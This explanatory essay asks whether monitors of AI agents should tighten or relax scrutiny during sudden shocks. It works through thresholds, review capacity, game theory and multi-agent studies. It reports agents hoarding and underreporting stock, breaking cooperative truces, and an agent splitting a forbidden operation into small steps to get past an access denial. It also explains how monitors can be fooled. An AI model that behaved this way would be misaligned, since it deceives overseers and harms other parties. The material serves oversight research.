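# Whether monitors should tighten or relax scrutiny of AI agents during environmental shocks

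## What a monitor decides when conditions change suddenly

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as placing orders, editing code, moving money or handing work to other agents. An organisation that runs many agents will usually want a monitor, a mix of software and people that checks what the agents do and picks out cases for closer examination. A common type of monitor estimates how agents normally behave and looks for behaviour that is very different.

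This kind of comparison gets harder when the agents' surroundings change suddenly. Honest agents then behave unusually too, so an agent that breaks the rules can look like one that is coping with the change. The monitor's operator has to choose between tightening scrutiny, because rule-breaking is easier to hide, and relaxing it, because most of the unusual behaviour is innocent.

### A supply failure

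Suppose a supermarket chain gives each store a purchasing agent. *Flowr* (2026) describes a similar agent for large supermarket chains, which calculates order sizes, compares suppliers on price, quality and reliability, and submits draft orders to a person for approval. The agents in our example also have a standing arrangement for shortages. Each reports how much of a scarce product its store has, and the stores share the stock in proportion to their sales.

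Then a port closes and the main supplier of cooking oil stops delivering. Within two days every agent has changed suppliers and placed larger orders than ever before. One agent orders far more than its store can sell, reports half of the order and keeps the rest. Its purchases look much like the other agents' in the order log.

The port closure is an *environmental shock*, a sudden change in the conditions agents work under (prices, supply, demand, rules, outages) that they did not cause. *Honest adaptation* is a change in an agent's behaviour that responds to the shock and stays within its permissions, such as the switch to a new supplier. *Disguised defection* is breaking a rule or a cooperative arrangement for gain in a way that looks like honest adaptation, as the hoarding agent does. The word "defection" comes from game theory and does not imply malice. The hoarder may just be pursuing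 the target of full shelves too hard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of how the company screens its coding agent's actions, describes this pattern as overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what its user would approve, so there is no hostile reasoning for a monitor to find.

Honest agents will not all adapt in the same way, either. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which AI agents choose suppliers around a possible disruption of the Suez route, a real disruption and a passing scare look identical for the first week. During that week, an agent can sign a 4-week contract at about 3% below the base price or lock in a price for 12 weeks at about 6% above it. Both choices are defensible on the evidence, so two honest agents can act very differently, and the range of honest behaviour widens.

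*MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, expects agents to adapt and judges their behaviour relative to their current goals. If an agent declares a new goal, the system checks that declaration against the agent's behaviour and the outside context. If behaviour drifts while the goal stays the same, the system raises an alert, as when a trading agent's position sizes keep deviating although its goal is still "portfolio optimization". During a shock, however, the honest purchasing agents also change their behaviour sharply under an unchanged goal, so the goal does little to separate them from the hoarder.

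### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A monitor that compares agents with a norm needs a number for the comparison. The *deviation score* says how far an agent's behaviour lies from what the monitor treats as normal. If a store's agent usually orders 100 cases of oil, give or take 10, then an order of 130 cases lies three times the usual spread above normal and could get a score of 3. The *alert threshold* is the score above which the monitor flags an agent for review. (What counts as normal is a choice in its own right, since, as *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports, limits that adapt to recent data let gradual defection pass while fixed limits raise false alarms as the environment drifts.)

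An agent is either honest or defecting, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't. That gives four outcomes, and different people bear the consequences of each.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest agent** | The order goes through and the store gets its oil. Nobody pays. | *False alarm.* The store waits for stock in the middle of a shortage, and a reviewer spends time on nothing. |
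| **Defecting agent** | *Miss.* The other stores run short, and the hoarding store gains. | The monitor pays for one review. The hoarding store loses its gain, provided that the reviewer sees what is going on. |

A false alarm immediately affects one store, whose manager will complain, while the harm from a miss is spread in small amounts across all the other stores and may be discovered weeks later or never. People who run a monitor will therefore hear much more about its false alarms than about its misses, which is a reason to be careful when all the complaints favor relaxing scrutiny.

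Anthropic has measured both false alarms and misses on real agents, though only for single actions in ordinary conditions. Its screen for Claude Code has two stages. A quick filter, told to err on the side of blocking, checks each risky action, and a slower model re-examines whatever the filter blocked. On its own, the filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of a set of overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That 17% is about nine of only 52 overeager actions, so it could easily be some way off. Still, one would expect a second look at blocked actions to reduce false alarms and let more dangerous actions through.

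### The case for each side

The argument for relaxing scrutiny starts with the number of cases to review. If honest behaviour becomes more varied and the threshold stays the same, more honest agents will cross it, but the number of reviewers won't automatically grow. *Review capacity* is the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. The definition includes "properly" because overloaded reviewers keep approving cases without really reading them.

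The best evidence on this concerns people who review AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands one by one. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them more careless than an owner would be, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces such approvals. But it is hard to explain the fall from 17% to 5% within the same study by either of these facts. The experiment did not include a shock, but a shock that multiplies alerts would also make reviewers less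 likely to refuse dangerous commands.

Tight scrutiny also harms honest agents. Stores most need their agents to find new suppliers quickly during a shortage, and a monitor that stops every unusual order prolongs the shortage.

The argument for tightening scrutiny is that defection is easiest to hide during a shock and may also be most profitable then. Hoarded oil, for example, is worth little in a normal week but more in a shortage. If the monitor relaxes in every emergency, an agent or owner who notices the pattern can wait for the next one to defect.

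An AI agent with a hard profit target will sometimes agree to cooperate with other agents and then not do so. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports results from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run competing simulated businesses. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, but over the whole set of runs it went back on a truce 11 times, while GPT did so twice and Kimi once. This evidence is limited because the simulation involved no shock and some of the arrangements were cartels whose collapse would have benefited customers.

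Financial regulators faced the same dilemma with people and firms in 2020. Trading volumes and volatility jumped at the start of the pandemic, and so did alerts from the systems that firms use to spot market abuse. *Market Watch 63* (2020), a newsletter from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, accepted that firms would handle the surge in different ways but warned them not to let it weaken their surveillance. It suggested that they later review areas that the volume of alerts might have masked. The regulator therefore did not insist that firms chase every alert at the time, though it also did not assume that the alerts they passed over were innocent.

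### Three settings that move separately

A monitor can tighten or relax scrutiny through three settings, and it can adjust each one independently.

The *alert threshold* determines which agents are flagged. Tightening the threshold means lowering it so that smaller deviations trigger an alert, and relaxing it means raising it.

*Audits* are checks that reviewers carry out, and here the monitor chooses how many to do and which agents to check. Reviewers can check flagged agents and also agents that raised no alert, for instance by random audit, which is a full check of a randomly chosen agent. The monitor tightens scrutiny by auditing more and relaxes it by auditing less.

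The *consequence of a flag* is what the monitor does after flagging an agent. It might log the case, ask for an explanation, hold one order, narrow the agent's authority or shut the agent down. People easily forget this setting, because in many systems crossing the threshold triggers one fixed response.

In 2020, British firms changed some monitoring settings without changing others. In *Market abuse in a time of coronavirus*, a speech she gave as the FCA's director of market oversight, Hoggett (2020) described some firms that moved staff from other compliance work to get through the alerts, which increases the number of reviews without changing the alert threshold. Other firms recalibrated their alerts, for example by comparing a trade with movements in a market index, so that a market-wide price swing no longer looked suspicious. Hoggett called recalibration reasonable if firms considered,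 documented and governed it. She did not relax the standard for reporting someone to the regulator. Firms still had to use the same process as before to decide whether the evidence gave reasonable suspicion.

She says this went tolerably well. Firms sent in fewer reports of suspicious trading in the early months, but the FCA saw no drop in their quality and no significant number of missing reports when it compared them with its own surveillance. That comparison would not reveal abuse that both the firms and the regulator overlooked.

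Work on AI agents offers several ways to vary the consequence of an alarm. When Anthropic's screen blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The system stops the agent and calls in the user only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent much like the ones in our supermarkets. Routine reorders go ahead unattended, while a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director. If, over a quarter, the agent keeps accepting unusually thin margins or pressing against confidentiality limits with newly found suppliers, it can keep working, but the system lowers the size of commitment it may make alone or requires a person to review its dealings with new suppliers. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose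 a similar graduated response for agents in banks. Their design responds to drift in an agent's reasoning in two stages, so that a single reading above the limit cannot trigger an irreversible action. Except for Anthropic's, these are designs rather than trials, and none of them deals specifically with shocks.

The dilemma is somewhat less severe when the monitor's settings are considered separately. If a flag shuts the agent down, lowering the threshold during a shortage badly hurts honest stores. If a person instead reviews the order within the hour while the agent keeps running, the same threshold does much less harm, at least until the reviewers run out of time. A monitor could also raise its threshold to keep the queue short while auditing more agents at random, which would be hard to describe as simply more or less scrutiny.

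### Monitoring in practice

In March 2026, OpenAI gave a rare description of a working monitor, which it uses to watch its own staff's coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session's messages, agent reasoning and tool use within 30 minutes of the session ending. It assigns the session a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

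Over five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories, each the record of one agent's run at a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day and at most around one in 10,000 trajectories. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. OpenAI escalated these cases to its safety oversight and security response teams. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual local set-ups, went unmonitored.

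In one of the cases, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a forbidden operation into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. The monitor was right to flag the workarounds, and the useful response was to fix the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its developer prompt had encouraged the behaviour, and after it changed the wording, such incidents became rarer but did not stop.

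The figures describe false alarms and workload better than they describe misses. The monitor caught every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the rate of misses on real traffic, so nobody knows how many of those tens of millions of sessions were bad.

### A constructed example

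We need to know how many agents are defecting to calculate what a setting does, so the made-up example below assumes a number. Its figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates from any real deployment.

- The monitor watches 10,000 agents. Of these, 20 are defecting (one in 500) and 9,980 are honest.
- Each agent gets one deviation score a day. In calm conditions honest scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1.
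- During the shock the standard deviation of the scores rises to 2. The mean stays at 0.
- Defection adds 4 to whatever score the agent would otherwise have had.
- Reviewers can properly examine 50 agents a day, or one in 200.

An honest agent's score is drawn from N(0, σ²) and a defecting agent's from N(4, σ²), where σ is 1 in calm conditions and 2 in the shock. The monitor flags every agent whose score exceeds the threshold *t*. Defection raises the mean score by 4 in both conditions, which is four standard deviations in calm conditions but only two in the shock.

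The set-up makes the monitor's job easier than it would be in practice. The monitor knows the exact spread of honest scores, whereas a real monitor would have to estimate it while conditions were still changing. Its reviewers make no mistakes on the cases they examine, unlike Anthropic's testers, and the defecting agents do not adjust their behaviour to stay under the threshold. The set-up also assumes 20 defectors in both calm and shock. In reality, the number could rise or fall during a shock, because a shortage changes both what an agent stands to gain by cheating and what it stands to lose if its partners stop cooperating.

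## Judging whether a shock makes defection more likely

The constructed example's figure of 20 defecting agents in 10,000 was an assumption. In a real emergency, the monitor has to estimate that number, and it can start from what an agent could gain or lose by breaking a rule.

### Gain, future and the chance of being caught

Suppose an agent can gain *g* by breaking a rule. The chance that someone catches it is *q*, and if that happens it loses *L*, which includes any penalty and also the value of the cooperation that its partners will withdraw. Breaking the rule pays when

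*g* > *q* × *L*.

A shock can make defection more likely by raising the gain from it, reducing the future benefits the agent would lose if caught, or lowering the chance of being caught. Suppose hoarding oil normally gains a store £100, the monitor catches half of all hoarders, and any store it catches loses a place in the sharing arrangement worth £1,000. The expected loss is £500, so hoarding doesn't pay.

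If the port closes, the hoard is worth £400, which is still less than the expected loss of £500. Suppose instead that the hoard stays at £100, but reviewers have so many alerts to check that the chance of being caught drops to 30%. The expected loss falls to £300, and hoarding still doesn't pay. If both things happen, hoarding does pay, because the store gains £400 against an expected loss of £300. A monitor that assessed each change separately would miss this.

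For an AI agent, the gain is whatever counts towards the target its owner gave it, such as full shelves. The loss is harder to define, because an agent may give no weight to the future of the sharing arrangement if it carries no memory between tasks and its instructions never mention the arrangement, even though its owner would care about that future. The inequality therefore describes owners and well-informed agents better than it describes agents in general.

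### Why cartels come under strain when demand is high

In the classic treatment of the gain from cheating, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) asked when firms' tacit agreement to keep prices high is hardest to maintain. They published the final version in 1986 as *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. Like stores sharing oil, cartel members need to keep a profitable arrangement going without a contract, though the comparison is odd because customers gain when a cartel collapses.

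In the main version of the model, *N* identical firms with the same constant unit cost set their prices in each period, after all of them have seen how strong demand is. If they cooperate, each earns an equal share of the monopoly profit, which we can call π. A firm that undercuts the others very slightly takes the whole market and earns about *N*π, so its gain from cheating is (*N* − 1)π. The other firms respond by pricing at cost forever, which leaves the cheat with no future profits. If *K* is the present value of those lost profits, cheating pays when

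(*N* − 1)π > *K*.

Strong demand today raises π but doesn't change *K*, because *K* depends on expected future demand and the model treats each period's demand as independent of the last. So above some level of demand, the temptation to defect is larger than the punishment.

In a made-up example, four firms would each earn 10 in a normal period and 30 in a boom. The two are equally likely, and a profit one period away counts for 80% of a profit today. The punishment for cheating is then 60. In a normal period, a firm would gain 3 × 10 = 30 by cheating, so the agreement holds. In a boom it would gain 3 × 30 = 90, so the firms cut their price until each earns only 20 and the gain from cheating falls to 60. (The average profit is then 15, and at a weight of 80% all future periods together count for four times that, which gives the punishment of 60.) If next period's profit counts for 75% instead,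 the punishment halves to 30 and each firm can earn only 10 in a boom, so a small change in how much the future matters has a large effect.

The firms in this model never cheat, because they foresee the temptation and reduce it by accepting lower profits. A supermarket chain could similarly cap how much oil each store may order during a shortage, which would reduce the gain from hoarding without extra monitoring.

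The result depends on each period being independent of the next, but real shocks often last. If shortages look likely to recur, a place in the sharing arrangement becomes more valuable, so stores have more to lose by defecting. A store that the chain is about to close has almost nothing to lose. Rotemberg and Saloner also concede that recessions can cause price wars in some models. The best-known example is Green and Porter's model, in which firms cannot see why prices fell.

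The evidence from real industries is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand, and to cement prices that fell when business was good. But *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of US manufacturing industries, found little support for price wars in either booms or recessions, although industries with high margins fitted the model somewhat better. The theory is a good reason to look for defection when gains are high, but it doesn't justify a confident numerical estimate of how likely defection is.

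### Why fraud pays when checkers expect honesty

The chance of being caught can also fall in good times, because checkers decide where to look based on what they expect to find. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) models investors who must choose which firms to fund. Only a firm's manager knows whether its project is good or bad. Investors see public information that is sometimes wrong, and they can pay to investigate a firm. A manager with a bad project can falsify the public information at a cost.

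The amount of fraud depends on how many good firms the investors expect:

- If they expect few, they investigate even firms with favourable information, so falsifying it achieves little.
- If they expect many, they fund firms with favourable information unchecked and investigate the others. A false report now gets a bad firm past the investigation, and fraud is at its highest.
- If they expect nearly every firm to be good, they fund firms with unfavourable information unchecked too. Bad firms get their money without having to lie.

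Fraud therefore peaks in good times but not in the very best ones. Povel and colleagues think this fits the 1990s, when investors were enthusiastic about telecoms and wildly enthusiastic about internet firms. The big frauds uncovered afterwards, such as WorldCom and Global Crossing, were mostly in telecoms. This example covers only one boom and was explained after the event, so it illustrates the model more than it tests it.

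The belief that most unusual orders during a port closure are innocent closely resembles the investors' optimism. It is also the main argument for raising the alert threshold, and it may well be true. But if the monitor approves every order that comes with a good explanation without checking it, and examines only the rest, an agent can benefit from giving a false explanation, and it can easily write "port closure" in the reason field.

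Making checks easier doesn't automatically solve this. In the model, a fall in the cost of investigation can increase fraud, because investors then investigate more of the firms with unfavourable information, which gives bad firms more reason to escape that group. A chain that hires extra reviewers and assigns them all to unexplained orders could likewise end up with more false explanations. The parallel isn't perfect, because investors are looking for good projects and don't much care about fraud itself, whereas a monitor whose job is to find defection can choose to check some well-explained orders as well.

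Investors' beliefs also lag behind events. When a boom ends, they keep trusting favourable reports for a while even though more firms are now bad, and Povel and colleagues expect the most fraud during this period. A monitor could make a similar mistake by accepting "port closure" as an explanation after the port has reopened.

### A favourable shock can need more scrutiny than a harmful one

A shock that is good for business can still make defection more likely, but people tend to associate emergencies with bad news and may not think to change the monitor's settings. Suppose a heatwave doubles a chain's sales of bottled water. Each pallet is now worth more to the store that holds it, and a manager who is pleased with the sales figures has little reason to query a large order. If water sales slump instead, the chain suffers, but a hoard of water is nearly worthless. On these facts, the monitor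 should audit water orders more during the heatwave and could reasonably audit them less during the slump.

What matters is how the shock changes the payoff from breaking a particular rule. The port closure is bad for the whole chain and still makes hoarding more attractive. For the rule against hoarding, a first assessment might look like this:

| Shock | Gain from hoarding | Future to lose | Chance of being caught |
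|---|---|---|---|
| A heatwave doubles sales for a week | Rises | Unchanged | Falls if large orders pass without questions |
| The port closes for a month | Rises sharply | Unchanged, or larger if more shortages look likely | Falls if alerts outnumber reviewers |
| Demand slumps for a month | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged or higher, since large orders stand out |
| The chain announces a store's closure | Unchanged | Nearly disappears for that store | Unchanged |
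| The stock-reporting system fails | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls sharply |

Monitors need to assess each rule separately. In a slump, for instance, an agent with a sales target has less reason to hoard and more reason to overstate its sales.

### How language-model agents behave when a resource runs short

All of this assumes that the decision-maker compares gains with losses. To find out whether AI agents do so, researchers have mostly used games in which several agents share a resource.

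Groups of agents manage a shared resource worse when it is scarce. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. The study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in 180 runs of 24 rounds each. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going, and could not talk to the others or see what they withdrew. Together the four needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. In the main comparison, only the reserve's peak refill rate varied, from 13.75 kWh a round down to 9.17.

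With the fast refill, no model let the average reserve fall below the half-full level. With the slowest refill, the reserve averaged 39% below that level for GPT, 46% for Gemini and 58% for Grok, and 29 of the 30 runs effectively emptied it. Telling the models to reason longer cut Gemini's shortfall to 10% but did not help the other two.

The agents had no rule about withdrawals to break, and draining the reserve wasn't in their own interest, so their overuse isn't clear evidence of defection under pressure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they gave each next round 95% of the weight of the present one. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the real models did. This match doesn't show that the models discount the future that heavily. The researchers note that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills and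 a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. An agent that overuses a resource because it is confused does harm without defecting strategically, and threatening it with more audits may not change what it does.

Letting agents make rules does little to protect them from severe scarcity. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated fishery in which five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round for 12 rounds. Rehm tested eight models from four providers, with 40 runs per condition. When the lake could sustain a catch of 50 units per round and the agents needed 35, the share of communities that survived without anyone starving was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75.0% with it. When the lake shrank until it could sustain only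 28 units, lawmaking raised that share from 0% to 2.5%.

Even the gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance is uncertain. Its p-value is .035 on its own but .211 after correction for the study's six comparisons. The failure under scarcity was mostly political, in that agents drafted laws that would have removed some members to save the rest, then voted those laws down. Starting the community with 100 units in a common treasury raised survival under the worst scarcity to 27.5%, mainly because agents shared out the stock and didn't need to remove anyone.

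*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that agents mostly don't change their behavior when the stakes change, although one would expect them to if they weighed gains against losses. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. The group does best by paying nothing if that probability is below one half, and by reaching exactly 120, or 20 each, if it is above.

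The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five paid about 20 at every level of risk above zero. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero and paying had no benefit. Human groups under the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

One model, Qwen3-235B, did something that looks a lot like well-timed defection. It usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, when nobody could retaliate. All-Qwen groups reached the target in 2% of games, and a single Qwen agent among five Gemini agents caused the group to miss it in 19 games out of 30. But Qwen skipped the last payment just as often whether or not the pool needed it, so the skipping seems to follow the round number rather than a calculation, though the result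 for the other members is the same either way.

Instructions had a larger effect than risk. With neutral wording and zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18.0 units on average. After the researchers added an opening stating that only its own cash payoff mattered, it paid 0.3. Rehm found a similar difference under fatal scarcity, where agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. So an owner who responds to a shortage by telling an agent to keep the shelves full whatever happens might raise the defection rate more than the shortage does.

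Owners can also make defection more likely by copying the agents that earn the most. Huynh and colleagues calculated what happens if agents that earn more than their groupmates replace the others. In a population of one six-agent group, this favoured Qwen, which contributed the least. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models were picked at random. In larger, randomly mixed populations, replacement favoured Gemini, which contributes its fair share, at moderate and high risk. If a chain copies the settings of the purchasing agent that did best in the first week of a shortage, it may be copying an agent that hoarded.

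### What happens after one agent defects, and what nobody has tested

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made defection certain by instructing one agent in a group of four to follow an uncooperative plan. They used six kinds of plan, including open greed, deception and threats. With GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, fully cooperative groups kept their resource going for all 12 rounds, while groups with a defector lasted 6.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. Groups of Mistral-7B agents collapsed after about one round with or without a defector, which again shows that weak agents can ruin a resource without any of them defecting.

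In one of the plans, "panic buying", the agent starts to grab resources once the stock falls below a set level, which is close to the behaviour that concerns a monitor here. However, the researchers' planning software writes that trigger into the agent's instructions, so the experiment is evidence about how much damage such an agent does, not about how often an agent would choose to behave this way.

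*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) has the closest result on the chance of being caught. In a simulation of ten simple programs, not language models, that copy their more successful neighbours, cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment in round 15. In the study's language-model experiments, the researchers compare rich with scarce resources but fix the level at the start of each run.

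None of these five studies tests whether an agent, without being told to, waits for a shock and then breaks a rule it used to follow. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues vary conditions only between runs. Rehm's lake does shrink during a run, but on a preset schedule, and he measures survival. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, agents broke truces without being told to, but the simulations included no shock.

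The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give agents a rule they can profit from breaking, introduce a shock at a random round in half of the runs, and count the breaches. A second version could also make reviews rarer during the shock, to separate the effect of a larger gain from that of weaker checking. For now, any estimate of how a shock changes AI agents' defection rate rests on theory about firms and on games that measure something else.

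### Estimating the rate when a shock arrives

A monitor still needs an estimate, and it can produce a usable one fairly quickly.

A monitor should first confirm the shock from sources the agents cannot influence. For the port closure, these might be the port authority's notices, the shipping company's schedule and wholesale prices outside the chain. The agents' own stock reports and orders don't count, because a false report of shortage may be part of the defection, and a rush of orders can create the shortage it seems to confirm. Even a market price is unreliable if the agents buy enough to move it.

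The monitor should also record when the shock began and which products and regions it affects, because these details limit which agents can use the shock as an explanation. For example, a closed oil terminal doesn't explain a double order of rice. When confirmation takes a while, as it would in the first week of the *STOCKTAKE* test, the monitor should record the shock as "unconfirmed" and give one estimate that assumes it is real and another that assumes it isn't.

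Next, the monitor lists, for each important rule, which agents could now profit more from breaking it, which have less to lose in the future, and which have become harder to check. The stores that could profit most from cheating may not be the ones that suffer most from the shock. The list should also include any agent whose owner has rewritten its instructions since the shock began.

The monitor can then write down a range for the defection rate. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 agents in the constructed example buy cooking oil. At the calm rate of one in 500, we would expect one defector among them and 19 among the other 9,500. The low end might be no change, which leaves the total at 20. For the high end, suppose one in ten of the oil buyers defects. That makes 50 defectors, or 69 with the 19 elsewhere.

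The defection rate has risen from 0.2% to about 0.7% across all agents, but from 0.2% to 10% among the oil buyers, so the monitor should keep a separate range for the exposed group. Both ends of the range affect the alert threshold, because its formula uses the defection rate to weigh misses against false alarms. The 10% figure is a judgement, and a monitor with a good reason to choose 2% should use that and record the reason.

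It is best to estimate whether the shock makes defection more likely before looking at the alerts it produces. Alerts will jump even if no agent defects, and someone who has just seen a queue of several hundred cases will find it hard not to raise the estimate. Completed reviews, which confirm that an agent defected or clear it, are a much better reason to revise the estimate.

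## Calculating what an alert threshold catches and costs during a shock

Once a monitor has a range for the defection rate, it can calculate what each alert threshold would do. The constructed example has 9,980 honest agents and 20 defectors, and the standard deviation σ of their scores doubles from 1 to 2 in the shock. Write Q(*z*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. On an average day, a threshold *t* then produces

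false alarms = 9,980 × Q(*t*/σ)

defectors flagged = 20 × Q((*t* − 4)/σ).

In calm conditions, a threshold of 3 is three standard deviations above the honest mean. The monitor flags Q(3) = 0.00135 of honest agents and Q(−1) = 0.841 of defectors, so it raises about 13 false alarms and catches 17 of the 20 defectors. In the shock, the same threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the honest mean. The shares flagged become Q(1.5) = 0.0668 and Q(−0.5) = 0.691, so the monitor raises 667 false alarms and catches 14 defectors.

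| Conditions and threshold | False alarms a day | Defectors flagged, of 20 | Defectors as a share of all alerts | Defectors found by 50 reviews drawn at random from the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, 3 | 13 | 17 | 56% | 17 |
| Shock, 3 | 667 | 14 | 2% | 1 |
| Shock, tightened to 2 | 1,583 | 17 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Shock, relaxed to 5.2 | 47 | 5 | 11% | 5 |
| Shock, relaxed to 6 | 13 | 3 | 19% | 3 |

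Relaxing the threshold to 6 returns false alarms to their calm level, because 6 is again three standard deviations above the honest mean, but the monitor then misses 17 defectors. Tightening it to 2 catches as many defectors as in calm conditions, but raises more than a hundred times as many false alarms. No threshold restores both calm levels, because the shock makes the honest and defecting scores overlap much more.

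Something similar happened in American hospitals in 2020 with a widely used program that scores patients for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) kept the alert threshold fixed and compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, because the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts and the hospital paused them.

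Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The rise is also far smaller than in the constructed example, partly because of where the threshold started. If scores are normal, doubling their spread multiplies alerts by fifty at a threshold three standard deviations out, but by less than three at a threshold that already flags 9% of cases. The jump should therefore be sharpest for monitors that rarely raise alerts in calm conditions.

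### What 50 reviews a day can find

The reviewers in the example can properly examine 50 agents a day. In calm conditions, the threshold of 3 flags about 30, and the reviewers examine them all. In the shock, it flags 681, of which only 14 are defecting, so if the reviewers pick 50 at random, they find about one defector.

Tightening the threshold to 2 halves the already small number of defectors caught. It adds about 917 honest agents to the queue and only three defectors. One in 49 of the agents already in the queue was defecting, compared with about one in 300 of those added, so each review is less likely to find a defector. Relaxing the threshold to 6 leaves a queue of 17 cases, which the reviewers finish with time to spare, and they find all three of the defectors in it.

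When reviewers read alerts at random, the best threshold is the one that produces as many alerts as they can review in a day. Here that threshold is about 5.2. Lowering it adds alerts that are less likely to be real problems, so a random review is less likely to find one, while raising it leaves some review capacity unused.

Reviewers can get the same result without moving the threshold if they read the highest scores first. The 50 highest scores in the shock are those above about 5.2, and they include about five defectors whether the official threshold is 2, 3 or 5. An operator who is arguing about the threshold during an emergency should probably check the reading order first. (Agents that can predict the reading order are a separate problem.)

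Even with the queue sorted by score, the 50 highest-scoring cases would include only about five defectors in the shock, compared with 18 in calm conditions. Doubling the number of reviews in the shock to 100 would catch only about seven, because the next 50 cases are less likely to involve defectors.

Designers of security software often leave this limit out. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems that analyse alerts about computer intrusions. Five of them ranked their alerts, but only one included the analyst's time as a parameter.

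### The threshold that costs least

A monitor can only carry out a limited number of reviews. To choose an alert threshold within that limit, it has to compare the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm. The standard method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on ambiguous evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with someone judging from a scowl whether another person is angry. Angry people scowl more on average, but the same scowl can come from someone who is concentrating, so the observer needs a cut-off and will make both kinds of mistake wherever they set it.

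Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a miss costs *M*, and a share *p* of the agents is defecting. Take all the agents whose score is *x*. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability density of that score among honest agents (roughly, how common it is) and *d*(*x*) its density among defectors. Then:

- flagging these agents costs *F* for each honest one, in proportion to *F* × (1 − *p*) × *h*(*x*)
- leaving them alone costs *M* for each defector, in proportion to *M* × *p* × *d*(*x*).

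Flagging is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second. Rearranged, this means flagging whenever

*d*(*x*) / *h*(*x*) > (*F* × (1 − *p*)) / (*M* × *p*).

The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more common the score is among defectors than among honest agents. The right side, *K*, is the strength of evidence that the monitor should require. *K* is larger when false alarms do more harm and when defectors are rarer.

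Rarity alone can greatly increase the number of false alerts for each true one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert for 87.6% of the other stays, but it still gave six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis had been as rare as defection in the constructed example (one case in 500), the same model would have given about 100 false alerts for every true one.

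For the two normal distributions in the example, the likelihood ratio simplifies to e^(4(*x* − 2)/σ²). It equals 1 at a score of 2, halfway between the honest and defecting means, and grows with the score. Setting it equal to *K* gives the best threshold:

*t* = 2 + (σ²/4) × ln *K*.

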